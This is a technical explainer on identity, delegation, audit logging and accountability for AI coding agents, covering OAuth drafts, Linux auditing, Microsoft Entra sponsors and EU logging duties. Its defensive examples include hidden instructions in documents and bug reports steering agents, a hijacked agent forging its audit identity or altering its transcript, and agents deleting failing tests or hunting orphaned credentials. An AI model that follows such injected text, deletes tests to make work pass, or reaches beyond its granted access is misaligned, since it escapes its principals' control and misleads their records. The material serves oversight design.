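The site controls its own tokens and may refuse a request or grant less than the agent asked for. The employer can see and stop connections centrally. Alice sees fewer prompts, but she doesn't approve the grant directly at the site, so it is evidence that her employer allows this kind of connection, not that she asked for this one. The employer is probably the right party to give approval for company data, but not for her personal accounts.

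Of the mechanisms in this area, only token exchange and DPoP are finished standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless somebody replaces them, so some of these expiry dates may already have passed.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Proposed Standard, January 2020 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Proposed Standard, September 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Version 11, July 2026. The working group has reached consensus and plans to submit the draft for final review in December 2026 |
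| Identity Assertion grant | Version 04, May 2026. A working-group draft, due to expire on 22 November 2026 |
| Raut's extension for agents | An individual's draft, due to expire on 23 November 2026 |
| McGuinness's actor profile | An individual's draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 |

"Proposed Standard" sounds provisional, but many widely used internet protocols never go beyond it.

### Research on delegation to agents

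*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes an early adaptation of OAuth to AI agents. It uses three tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do. Users could also state limits in ordinary language, which software would turn into precise rules that people can inspect. A company could adopt the scheme without replacing its login system.

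*Overlaying Governance* argues for keeping those limits in a central database rather than in any token. A token's contents are fixed once the server has issued it, but an agent may need another agent halfway through a job, or Alice may move to another project. The database stores delegations as relations, such as "Alice delegates to Planner until midnight", and the system checks them on every request. A relation can carry conditions on time or place, or limit how many times an agent may delegate onward.

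Under the paper's access rule, an agent may use a resource if some person has permission to use it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organization that covers the resource. The paper proves that its rules never grant an agent access when any of these conditions fails, and that adding the rules to an existing system leaves people's own permissions unchanged.

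In the paper's example, Alice delegates to an agent called Planner, which lets DocReader read documents and Copilot write to the repository. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The instruction may influence DocReader, but the system blocks any push DocReader attempts, because nobody gave it permission to push.

This is a good example of what separate delegations can do, with two qualifications. First, the basic rules follow the same chain of delegations for every permission, so DocReader's read-only limit seems to depend on an extra condition that somebody has to write correctly. Second, DocReader's job is to report on the document, and if its summary passes the hidden instruction to Copilot, which has permission to push, all three parts of the rule are met.

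The evaluation measured speed and memory use. It compared two ordinary permission systems, modeled on Google Drive and Slack, with versions of them that included agents, in 13 scenarios of up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations. Each test ran 1,000 operations.

| Measure | Result with agents added |
|---|---|
| Median time for a check | Up to 1.32 times the original |
| Mean time for a check | Up to 2.2 times the original |
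| Median check in the largest scenario | 6.8 milliseconds, against 5.3 |
| Median time to record a delegation | 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds |
| Memory | 0.95 to 1.2 times the original |

Alice wouldn't notice the median delays. The mean grew faster because a few checks in the larger systems were slow. Some of the slowdown may come from writing new delegations rather than from the agents' rules, since these writes made up a fifth of the operations in the versions with agents, while the originals only ran checks. All the data were synthetic. The tests show that a company could consult a database on every request without much delay, but they don't test whether administrators would write good delegations, or how the scheme would work between companies that don't share a database.

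### Valid tokens for unwanted actions

Alice asked her agent only to fix one bug on one branch of one repository and open one change request. The scope in the agent's token, `code:write`, covers every file in every repository that the site lets both Alice and the agent change. Most services don't offer scopes much narrower than this.

Zhou and Zhang describe how limits disappear in this kind of translation. A user permits an agent to send a particular summary to a particular person, and the policy records both limits correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service validates the credential, finds it genuine and delivers the summary to somebody else. Each component worked properly. They state the condition that the whole system should satisfy as:

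```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives everything those credentials and rules would allow, and α translates that back into the terms of the policy. The condition holds if the result contains nothing outside ⟦P⟧, the set of actions the policy permits. In the mail example, the result contains deliveries to strangers, so the condition fails.

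Some services can accept more detailed permissions. Parecki and colleagues allow for an OAuth extension that replaces a scope word with a structured description, which could identify one repository and one branch. The service has to support the extension, and somebody has to know at the start which branch the job needs. Zhou and Zhang also suggest that tools come with "effect contracts" listing the data an operation can read, whom it can send data to and what it can change. A contract that omitted an effect would be worse than no contract, because the operation would still pass the check.

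Even a narrow token can't establish that Alice wanted a particular action. Like a SPIFFE credential, it remains valid when a stranger uses a bug report to persuade the agent to add a back door to the file it is fixing. Even without hostile text, an agent might tidy up three neighboring files while fixing a bug, all within its permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and reports that none of the access-control papers in a review of 39 works addressed the problem.

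A token can also remain valid after the permission behind it has been used up. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, and the user receives two items. The same can happen if an agent retries a purchase after a timeout without knowing that the first attempt succeeded. Banks and airlines solved much of this with reservations and with identifiers that let a service recognize a repeated request. But those methods depend on the retry being the same request. An agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or trying another shop, in which case the identifier no longer matches.

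Zhou and Zhang leave several problems open. An agent often has to look around before anyone can tell what access the task needs, so the first grant is partly a guess. When an agent summarizes its sources, the summary can leave out that the user approved sending a report to only one person. Some services can't cancel a pending request or report what happened to it, so it is hard to guarantee that a withdrawn permission has taken effect. Researchers also lack good benchmarks, and a test in which the agent behaves well doesn't reveal excess permissions that it never used.

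### Approval prompts and single operations

Asking Alice before each action is a limited remedy for an uncertain token. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and people who face constant prompts get used to clicking "allow".

Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of agent misuse across 13 frameworks. It found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly answering approval prompts. The reports don't measure how carefully people read prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of consent fatigue, but they do suggest why people turn prompts off. The study's proposed file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots, so that users can review the changes and undo them. Alice already has something similar for code, since a change request takes effect only after a colleague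 accepts it.

Some actions, such as deleting a database or paying a supplier, can't wait in a staging area. For these, an approval is more useful if it applies to one exact operation. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a scheme for payments in *Provable Authority*. Their company, ChainIT, sells it. The software calculates a hash of the whole transaction, including the payer, the recipient, the amount and a time limit. A person approves that hash, and the system issues a credential that works once, for that transaction only. If the transaction changes afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails.

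Suppose Alice's agent needs to delete an old branch. If she gave it an ordinary token, she has in effect approved deletions in general. If she instead approves a single operation, the agent may only delete `fix-142-old` in the `shop` repository within the next five minutes. It can't use this approval twice or use it to delete `main`. Zhou and Zhang describe a related design, SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out the approved operation itself, much like a credential broker that waits for the user's consent.

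The prompt has to come from software that the agent can't influence, and it has to describe the real operation. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can call the deletion of a production database "cleaning up test data". Alice also has to understand what she is approving. In the PocketOS case, a prompt that identified the volume to be deleted only by a long random string might not have helped, but one that added "contains the production database" very likely would have.

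Exact approvals would tire people as quickly as any other kind if agents needed them for everything. Blackburn and colleagues let an agent pay known recipients within set limits by itself, but involve a person when the recipient is new, the amount is too high or the payment is irreversible. Alice's employer could similarly let the agent edit a branch and open change requests by itself, but involve a person in deletions, releases and changes to permissions. Zhou and Zhang would also let one approval cover a group of related operations while its conditions still hold, and have the prompt show whether the agent could do the job with less access.

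## Recording who did what and who answers for it

A delegation token is useful for a few minutes, but questions about an agent's work often come later. Suppose Bob is reviewing a change request from Alice's agent and notices that a test file is missing. He needs to know which agent deleted it, who that agent was working for, what authority it had, what instruction it was following and what the result was.

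This information is spread across several logs. The laptop's operating system can record accounts and files, the authorization server records the tokens it issues, the code-hosting site records the requests it receives, and the harness usually keeps a transcript of the session.

| Question | Operating system | Token issuer | Remote service | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Its account and process | The actor in the token | The actor, if the token names one | The agent, and often its helpers |
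| For whom? | Sometimes, through the login | The subject of the token | The subject of the token | Whoever gave the instruction |
| Under what authority? | The account's permissions | Scope, audience and expiry | The permissions it checked | Any approvals in the session |
| On what instruction? | No | No | No | The request and the text the agent read |
| With what result? | Whether a local action succeeded | Whether it issued a token | Whether the request succeeded | What each tool returned |

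Only the transcript records what the agent was told, including everything it read while working. If a stranger's comment in the bug report led to the deletion, the other three logs could look the same as if Alice had asked for it.

NIST treats this as an open problem. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent. They also ask how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorization so that the person can't later deny having given it, a property called non-repudiation.

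### Two identities in one Linux record

Linux has an audit system that can record both Alice and her agent in the same entry. Part of the kernel watches the requests that programs make, and a background service writes the relevant ones to disk. SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* points out that this doesn't make the computer any safer by itself, because auditing blocks nothing. An administrator also has to choose what to record. If the agent's UID is 1001, two useful rules are:

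```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -F euid=1001 -k agent-run
-w /srv/work -p wa -k agent-files
```

The first rule records every program that starts under the agent's account. The second records changes to the shared project folder, whoever makes them. The words after `-k` are labels for searching the log.

Besides its real and effective user IDs, each Linux process has a login identifier, which appears in the log as `auid`. It is the UID of the account that logged in. Every process started from that login inherits it, and switching accounts with `sudo` doesn't change it. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates this with a user whose UID is 1000. The user becomes root through `sudo` and then starts another shell, and the login identifier is 1000 each time. The Solaris operating system had the same feature before Linux did. Oracle's *SunSHIELD Basic Security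 Module Guide* describes an audit ID that stayed the same even after a user became root.

Alice's UID is also 1000. She logs in, types `sudo -u agent -i` and starts the harness. When the agent deletes the test file, the log gets an entry like this one, which leaves out some fields:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1796119500.412:8841): success=yes
  ppid=25400 pid=25616 auid=1000 uid=1001 euid=1001 ses=12
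  comm="rm" exe="/usr/bin/rm" key="agent-files"
type=CWD msg=audit(1796119500.412:8841): cwd="/srv/work/shop"
type=PATH msg=audit(1796119500.412:8841):
  name="tests/orders.py" nametype=DELETE
```

The three parts have the same event number, 8841, because they describe one request to the kernel. `rm` deleted `tests/orders.py` at 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The effective UID, 1001, is the agent's, and the login identifier, 1000, is Alice's. The `ses` field gives the login session number, so an investigator can tell this login from Alice's others.

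Bob can conclude that a program running as the agent deleted the file during a session that Alice had opened. He can't yet conclude that the agent chose to do it, because Alice could have typed the same command in the agent's shell and produced the same numbers. If an earlier entry shows that the parent process, 25400, was the harness, the agent is more likely than Alice to have issued the command. Two agents that Alice starts in the same session under the same account would have identical values for `auid`, `uid` and `ses`, which is another reason to give each agent its own account.

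Some ready-made audit rules would miss the deletion. The ATO Pathways compliance check *Record Events When Executables Are Run As Another User* recommends recording any program that starts with different real and effective user IDs. This rule records `sudo` itself, because Alice starts it and it runs with root's rights. But `sudo` normally sets both IDs to 1001 before it starts the agent's shell, so the IDs match and the rule doesn't record what the agent runs from then on.

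### When the login identifier is missing or misleading

The `pam_loginuid` module sets the login identifier. According to Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, only programs that start a session should use it, such as the login screen, the SSH server and the job scheduler cron. If `sudo` used it, the module would replace the person's number with that of the new account. A bug report called *PAM misconfiguration for auditd results in audit trail loss* describes systems where this happened because the module was in the configuration for many programs at once. On such a system, the entry for the deleted file would have `auid=1001`, and nothing in it would point to Alice.

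The way an agent starts therefore affects what its records can prove:

| How the agent starts | Login identifier | Link to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Alice runs `sudo -u agent -i` | 1000 | Alice's login |
| Alice runs `ssh agent@localhost` | 1001 | Only in the SSH server's log, through her key |
| cron runs a job from the agent's own schedule | 1001 | None |
| systemd starts a service when the computer boots | Unset | None |

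Alice's nightly library updater could be in either of the last two rows. An unset identifier has the value −1, but the log may show it as 4294967295 because UIDs can't be negative (Grubb, 2006, *AUDIT_GETLOGINUID(3)*). Many audit rules, including the one from ATO Pathways, skip processes with an unset identifier, so they would ignore an agent that runs as a service.

A log entry with no name is still better than one with the wrong name. In *auid of a script started by a daemon process*, Grubb (2017), who works on Linux auditing at Red Hat, answered an administrator who had logged in, switched accounts and started an application that other people then used. The log recorded every file they opened through it under the administrator's login identifier. The same would happen if Alice started an agent from her terminal and let Bob send it requests. Grubb advised starting such programs through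 systemd, which leaves the identifier unset. The log then doesn't attribute Bob's actions to Alice, but the agent itself has to record that the request came from Bob.

An unset identifier also makes forgery possible. According to the Linux kernel's *Audit Login UID*, a process can set an unset identifier without special permission. A hijacked agent running as a service could therefore set its identifier to Alice's, 1000, and its later actions would appear to come from her login. The kernel logs the change, but somebody has to notice it. An administrator can avoid the problem by having systemd open a login session for the service, so that it starts with the agent's identifier already set.

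Once the identifier is set, only a process with a particular administrative privilege can change it. A US government security guide for Red Hat's Linux requires the stricter setting `--loginuid-immutable`, which prevents even root from changing it (STIG Viewer, 2024). The setting can be inconvenient. The kernel patch *audit feature to set loginuid immutable* mentions people who couldn't log in to containers they had started by hand, because the containers had already inherited their identifiers.

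For a service, a separate register has to provide the link to a person. An entry for the library updater might give its name, UID, the team it works for, the person who installed it and the person who answers for it. The register also has to keep old entries. SUSE warns administrators not to renumber accounts, because the audit system can't track the change and old records become hard to interpret. systemd reuses the UIDs of its temporary accounts, so for these the register should record the service's name and when it held each UID.

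### Finding agents in Microsoft Entra's logs

Entra's logs have a different problem, because Microsoft fitted agents into the categories it already had for people and programs. Microsoft lists how each kind of entry appears in the audit log:

| What acted | How the log classifies it | Value of `agentType` |
|---|---|---|
| Agent blueprint | Application | `agenticApp` |
| Agent identity | Service principal | `agenticAppInstance` |
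| Agent's user account | User | `agentIDuser` |
| A person or an ordinary program | User, application or service principal | `notAgentic` |

The `agentType` field lets an administrator tell the payments team's library updater from any other program, and an agent's user account from an employee's. The classification alone doesn't show these differences. Another field, `blueprintId`, identifies the blueprint, or template, an agent was built from, so an administrator who discovers a fault in one updater can find the activity of all the others built from the same blueprint.

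Microsoft's pages differ on how easy it is to identify agents in audit logs. In an FAQ current in June 2026, Microsoft says the logs don't distinguish agents "by default" and tells administrators to look up each account's ID, or to use the correlation ID in the sign-in log to find out who was involved. A Microsoft article on logging already described the `agentType` field in May and still did in September. Both pages can be correct, because the field identifies agents even though an event's category doesn't. Administrators should use the field where it exists and otherwise use the lookup.

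Microsoft Graph activity logs record requests to Microsoft's main programming interface. As of June, they listed agent identities as applications and the agents' user accounts as users, with nothing to mark either as an agent. To identify the agents, an administrator still has to match the log entries against the sign-in logs.

A search of the logs for agent activity can be incomplete for two reasons. A script that reads the audit log through Microsoft Graph receives the value `agentIDuser` only if its request includes the header `Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members`. Without that header, a search for the value could miss the agents that look most like people. Agent sign-ins can also be in any of four sign-in logs, because some agents use a person's permissions and others use their own. The administration website has an "Is Agent" filter for finding these sign-ins.

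Companies that already monitor sign-ins must also update their alerts. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules don't cover the new values. It rates the update as little work because it doesn't require a new logging system.

### Who can alter each log

A log is weak evidence against anyone who can edit it. In Alice's case, the transcript is the most informative log, but it is also the easiest for a hijacked agent to change, because the harness usually writes it under the same account that runs the agent's commands.

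| Log | Who can alter or delete it | A useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent's account, and root | Send each entry to a program under another account |
| Linux audit log | Root on the laptop | Copy entries to another computer immediately |
| Token issuer's log | The employer's identity administrators | Give reading and administration to different people |
| Remote service's log | The service's operator | Keep a copy with the employer |

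A separate logging program could accept new entries from the harness but offer no way to change old ones. A hijacked agent could still send false entries, but it couldn't remove the record of the bug report that misled it.

The Linux audit log is safe from the agent as long as the agent can't become root. An administrator can also lock the audit rules with `auditctl -e 2`, and nobody can then change them without restarting the computer, but root can still delete the log files. The developer who wrote the kernel patch on login identifiers said that "claiming tamper-proof-ness is a lie", because anyone with the privilege to control auditing can switch it off.

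A more realistic goal is a tamper-evident log, in which people can detect changes even if they can't prevent them. A common method is to store a hash with each record, calculated from that record and the previous hash:

```
h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(h1, record 2)
h3 = H(h2, record 3)
```

If somebody edits record 2, its hash no longer matches `h2`. They can recalculate `h2`, but then `h3` is wrong, and so is every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the employer has to copy the latest hash regularly to a computer the intruder doesn't control. If it does this every ten minutes, the intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of records without contradicting a saved copy. Because the hashes protect only records already in the log, they can't show that an entry was false from the start or that an event was never logged.

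Logs can also disappear without any attack. By default, SUSE's audit system keeps five 8-megabyte files and then overwrites the oldest. If each event takes about a kilobyte, the files hold roughly 40,000 events, and a coding agent that runs large test suites could fill them within days. If the disk runs out of space, the audit system stops logging by default.

Copying everything to a central server solves this but gives attackers another target. A transcript may include passwords that a command printed or customer data that the agent opened while looking for the bug. The employer therefore has to restrict who can read the logs as carefully as who can edit them.

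### Joining the logs

Bob's question about the missing file involves several logs, so he needs a way to match their entries. The simplest method is for the harness to create an identifier for each job and include it wherever it can. Here the job is `7f3a`:

| Time (UTC) | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Transcript | Job `7f3a`: Alice asks for a fix to bug 142 |
| 10:00:10 | Token issuer | Token `t-91` for Alice and the coding agent, job `7f3a` |
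| 10:04:59 | Transcript | Job `7f3a`: the harness starts process 25616 to run `rm tests/orders.py` |
| 10:05:00 | Laptop's audit log | Event 8841: process 25616 deletes the file |
| 10:07:31 | Code-hosting site | Change request opened with token `t-91` |

The laptop's kernel doesn't track jobs, so its audit entry has no job identifier. The transcript links the entry to a job by recording each command's process number. Linux reuses process numbers, so the times must match too, which requires the systems' clocks to agree. The audit log also omits the computer's name by default, so an employer that collects logs from many laptops should add it.

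Bob can trust some identifiers more than others. A hijacked harness could write another job's number in its transcript or in a commit message, but it can't change the number inside a signed token, such as a Transaction Token. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent through a token exchange, the nested actor records in the new token preserve the order of the handoff. The most reliable links are therefore those that the token issuer and the remote service recorded independently of the agent.

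### Using the agent's name as an excuse

Suppose the joined logs show that Alice asked only for a bug fix and that the agent deleted the test because it was failing. Bob can tell from them what happened, but not who should have prevented it or who has to repair the damage.

A reasonable objection is that separate identities make it harder to hold anyone responsible. When the agent used Alice's identity, the log showed the name of a person who could be asked to explain what happened. If the log shows the agent's name instead, Alice and her manager can both blame the agent, which can't be disciplined or pay for the damage, and the company might even find that convenient.

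Alice could make the same excuse if the agent borrowed her account, by blaming the agent for anything done in her name. A separate name at least shows whether the agent was involved. More importantly, the record must always link the agent's name to the person who gave the instruction, through a login identifier or a delegation token, and to the person or organization that put the agent into service, through a register.

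This also protects Alice. If the record includes her request and the comment that misled the agent, she can show that she didn't ask for the deletion. Although she has to explain the deletion, she isn't necessarily at fault. She may have given a careless instruction, but the fault could also lie with whoever gave the agent too much access, or with the developer of a harness that let the agent delete tests without asking.

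### What a sponsor answers for

Entra has a formal role for the person behind an agent. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* defines a sponsor as "a human user who is accountable for the agent's lifecycle and access decisions". Microsoft separates this from technical administration and from the agent's place in the organization:

| Role | What the person answers for | What the role allows | Does Entra require one? |
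|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The agent's purpose, its access and whether it is still needed | Disabling the agent, deleting it in a way others can undo, changing its sponsors | Yes |
| Owner | Its settings and credentials | All of this, plus changing settings, re-enabling, restoring and permanently deleting the agent | No |
| Manager | Its place in the organization's hierarchy | Requesting access for the agent's user account | No |

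Microsoft changed the documented limits of the sponsor's role in September 2026. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a sponsor can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, so an owner or administrator has to reverse a mistake. This seems sensible, because a worried sponsor can stop the agent quickly, and a technical person has to decide that it is safe before restarting it. In a security incident, the sponsor may also have to judge whether the agent's behavior was expected.

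Entra won't create an agent identity or blueprint without a sponsor, but the sponsor might be whoever was convenient at the time rather than someone well chosen. If a person creates an agent through an app and names nobody, Entra makes that person the sponsor, unless they hold one of the roles for administering agents. A program that creates agents without a user has to name a sponsor.

The sponsor can also be a group, in which case every member has a sponsor's rights. A group makes it more likely that someone is available when the agent misbehaves, but each member may assume that another is watching it. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent identity, including at most five groups. An employer that wants one person to answer for each agent has to make that rule itself and needs a way to hand over the role when a sponsor leaves.

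A sponsor doesn't answer for everything the agent does. If Alice's employer provides one coding agent for the whole department, the sponsor might be the head of the tools team, who should be able to explain why the agent may write to the `shop` repository. The sponsor would know nothing about bug 142, so Alice should be able to explain that request. Sponsors also risk becoming scapegoats, because they can't change the agent's settings. An owner who chose those settings should have to explain them, but Entra doesn't require an agent to have an owner.

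### Whether Alice may approve her agent's change

Companies often require a second person to approve important work, so that nobody can make a harmful change alone. This is called separation of duties. In code review, it usually means that the author of a change can't approve it. An agent complicates this rule, because an employee could ask the agent to write a change and then approve it as though someone else had written it.

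GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it. In effect, GitHub treats the person who instructs Copilot as a co-author of the change.

The rule works because GitHub has a record of who gave Copilot the task. If Alice's agent has its own ordinary GitHub account, as Chang's does, GitHub treats the two accounts as unrelated, and Alice's approval would normally count. She couldn't approve the change if the agent had borrowed her identity, because it would be in her name. A separate identity can therefore weaken code review if the site has no record of whom the agent is working for. An employer can fix this with a delegated identity, or by barring whoever instructs an agent from giving the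 required approval for its changes.

GitHub also separates writing code from running it. By default, its automated workflows don't start when Copilot uploads a change, because the workflows may have access to secrets. A person has to inspect the change and click a button first, although administrators can turn this requirement off.

Since September 2026, an AI can also be the reviewer. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's approval can count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new upload cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could automatically review changes written by bots, including its own coding agent.

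If an employer lets Copilot both write and approve changes, Copilot could approve its own work. If the repository required only one approval, no person would have to approve the code. Two copies of a model are a poor substitute for two people because they may overlook the same mistakes, and a hidden instruction that misled the copy that wrote the code could also mislead the copy reviewing it. It would be safer to let Copilot approve only changes to low-risk files, such as documentation, and to require a person to approve everything else.

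### The Singapore Consensus and the EU's logging duties

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes "Traceable Identity" among its ten principles for managing agents. The principle is that people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. Each agent therefore needs a unique identifier that others can verify, and limited-scope credentials that expire and that the agent can't pass on. The identifier lets a service check which agent it is dealing with, an investigator attribute an action, and an operator find the agent to stop it.

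The principle divides the work among several parties. The model's developer should announce major changes to the model so that others can recheck the agent before trusting it under the same name. The agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, and the company using the agent decides what each identity may do. In a separate principle on auditability, the Consensus, which is not binding, recommends recording tool use, results, rejected plans and the influence of documents the agent retrieved. Those records would cover the stranger's comment in Alice's case.

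The European Union's AI Act does impose logging duties, but not yet and not on every agent. Under European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this and the other duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the general date on which the Act began to apply. The new dates, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives them, are:

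| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Alice's coding agent would not normally be high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to her bug fix. They could apply if her employer used an agent to choose which job applicants to interview.

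Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says that the provider, the company that supplies the system, must keep any logs under its control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute describes the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. An employer that relied on SUSE's default audit settings for part of this record could lose that part long before the six months were up.

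The Act requires enough logging to trace how a system functioned, but such logs don't necessarily record who was responsible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors won't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. In the hiring example, the log might show that the agent rejected an applicant and that a manager clicked "approve". On the paper's interpretation of the law, it would also need to show whether the manager was supposed to check the agent's reasons and had opened the application. Regulators may settle for less, but an employer would need the same information to decide whether the manager or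 the agent's sponsor should answer to the applicant.

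## Maintaining, revoking and testing agent identities

Alice's employer might register her coding agent in March, move it to a new model in June and give it access to a second repository in August. In October, the agent's sponsor might leave the company. The agent's UID, SPIFFE name and identity in the logs could stay the same throughout. A permission check would then not show that the facts behind the original approval had changed, so someone has to keep the record of those facts up to date.

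### From registration to deletion

| Event | What the employer should do |
|---|---|
| Registration | Record the agent's name, purpose, harness, model, accounts, permissions and sponsor, and the date of the next review |
| Periodic review | Ask the sponsor whether the agent is still needed, and remove permissions it hasn't used |
| New model or harness | Repeat the tests before the new version gets the old permissions |
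| New purpose | Get the sponsor's approval again, or create another identity |
| Suspension | Disable the identity and stop its programs, but keep its files and logs |
| Deletion | Remove the account, credentials and permissions, but keep the register entry |

The *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* from Entrust, which sells identity products, recommends naming a business owner and a technical owner when creating an agent, and confirming both names periodically. That would fill a gap in Entra, which requires only a sponsor.

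Replacing an agent's model is the easiest change to miss. Suppose the agent always asked Alice before deleting a file, but stops doing so with the new model. Its permissions haven't changed, but the employer had unknowingly been relying on the old model's behavior.

An agent usually needs a separate identity for a new purpose that requires new permissions. If the nightly library updater also starts publishing releases, and the employer adds that permission to its existing account, every routine update runs with permission to publish. If publishing had its own identity, a hijacked update could not use the updater's account to publish a release.

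An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone editing the agent. Microsoft lets agents inherit permissions to act for users from their blueprint, the template they share. An administrator can list the inherited permissions one by one or choose "all allowed" for a given service. With "all allowed", agents automatically get any permission that someone later grants to the blueprint for that service. If twenty teams' updaters share a blueprint and someone grants it permission to read calendars because one team needs it, all twenty updaters may get that permission. A reviewer who checks only an agent's own entry could miss the change. Microsoft recommends starting with a short explicit list.

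### What should get its own identity

An employer could create one identity for each product, deployment, task or running copy of an agent. Suppose 200 programmers each have a deployment of the same coding agent and give it 20 tasks a day, and the harness starts one main agent and four helpers for each task.

| What gets an identity | How many identities | Copies sharing one identity in a day |
|---|---|---|
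| The product | 1 in total | 20,000 |
| Each deployment | 200 in total | 100 |
| Each task | 4,000 new ones a day | 5 |
| Each running copy | 20,000 new ones a day | 1 |

Attribution improves with every row, but the number of identities soon becomes unmanageable. Reviewing 200 deployments twice a year, at 15 minutes each, takes 100 hours. One identity per copy would create five million identities over 250 working days, too many to review individually.

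Vendors disagree about how finely to divide agent identities. Entrust wants a unique identity for each instance because "sharing accounts destroys traceability". The design proposed in a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also gives each instance its own cryptographic identity when it starts, along with a token for that task alone. A broker issues the token and refuses any request above a limit set in advance for the application. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, would instead keep the agent's identity stable and change its permissions from task to task. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public a related question, whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task.

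These positions are fairly easy to combine. The deployment can have the lasting identity, with a sponsor and a review date, and each job can get a short-lived credential that contains the job's number and, where it matters, the copy's number. These credentials need no separate review, because they expire and can never allow more than the deployment itself is allowed to do. An investigator can still trace a deletion to one copy.

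A helper that does riskier work than the others needs different permissions, not just a different number. A helper that reads strangers' bug reports shouldn't be able to upload code just because the main agent can. The harness would have to run the helper as a separate process under another account.

### Agents that nobody answers for

An orphaned account still works, but nobody is responsible for it any more. Its sponsor may have left, or the project may have ended and everyone assumed that somebody else had switched the agent off.

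Forgotten credentials cause the same trouble. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) cites the breach of Drift, a sales chat product owned by the software company Salesloft. Access tokens remained active for months after the work they served had ended, and the breach affected more than 700 organizations. Agents add to the risk because they can find and use such credentials themselves. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for orphaned credentials to gain more access, and PocketOS's agent did something similar.

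When an agent's sponsor leaves the organization, Microsoft Entra automatically transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. Administrators can also set up workflows that email the manager and any cosponsors when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs. Microsoft presents the templates for these workflows as a way to prevent orphaned agents.

The transfer ensures that the agent has a named sponsor, but that person may know little about it. Alice's manager may never have heard of the library updater, and a manager who loses a whole team could inherit dozens of agents in a week. It would be sensible to treat an automatic transfer as temporary. The employer could disable the agent if the new sponsor doesn't confirm its purpose within, say, two weeks.

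Expiry dates protect better against neglect. In Entra, an organization can grant an agent's permissions through an access package, a bundle of permissions that expires. The sponsor is notified beforehand and can request an extension, which needs a new approval. If the sponsor ignores the notice, the access ends. The expiry covers only permissions granted through the package, so an agent may keep others that an administrator granted directly.

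An inactivity policy would catch agents that still have a sponsor but are no longer needed. Microsoft's management guide doesn't include a rule that disables agents after a period without use. An administrator can look for idle agents in the sign-in logs, but has to choose the period carefully. A 90-day limit would catch most abandoned agents, but it would also catch an agent that runs only once a year to prepare the annual accounts. Disabling idle agents is better than deleting them, because the accounts department could then get its agent back the same day.

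### What deletion leaves behind

Automatically created accounts need automatic removal, but it is easy to leave something behind, as happened in Microsoft's Windows preview. On some company computers, Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, created a profile for the Copilot Actions account and didn't remove it when the conversation ended or the application closed. Microsoft told administrators in December 2025 that the leftover profiles are normally in `C:\Users`, with names ending in a dollar sign, and that it was working on a fix that would remove them.

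A leftover folder is mostly a nuisance, but it makes an inventory less reliable. An administrator who counts profile folders would count agents that have already finished. More dangerous leftovers are possible when Alice deletes the `agent` account on her Linux laptop by hand:

| What remains | What could happen later |
|---|---|
| Files outside the agent's home directory | A new account with UID 1001 would own them |
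| The SPIRE entry for UID 1001 | A new account with that number could collect the coding agent's credential |
| The agent's SSH key at the code-hosting site | Anyone with a copy could still upload code |
| The `agent` role in PostgreSQL | A new account called `agent` might be able to log in to the database |

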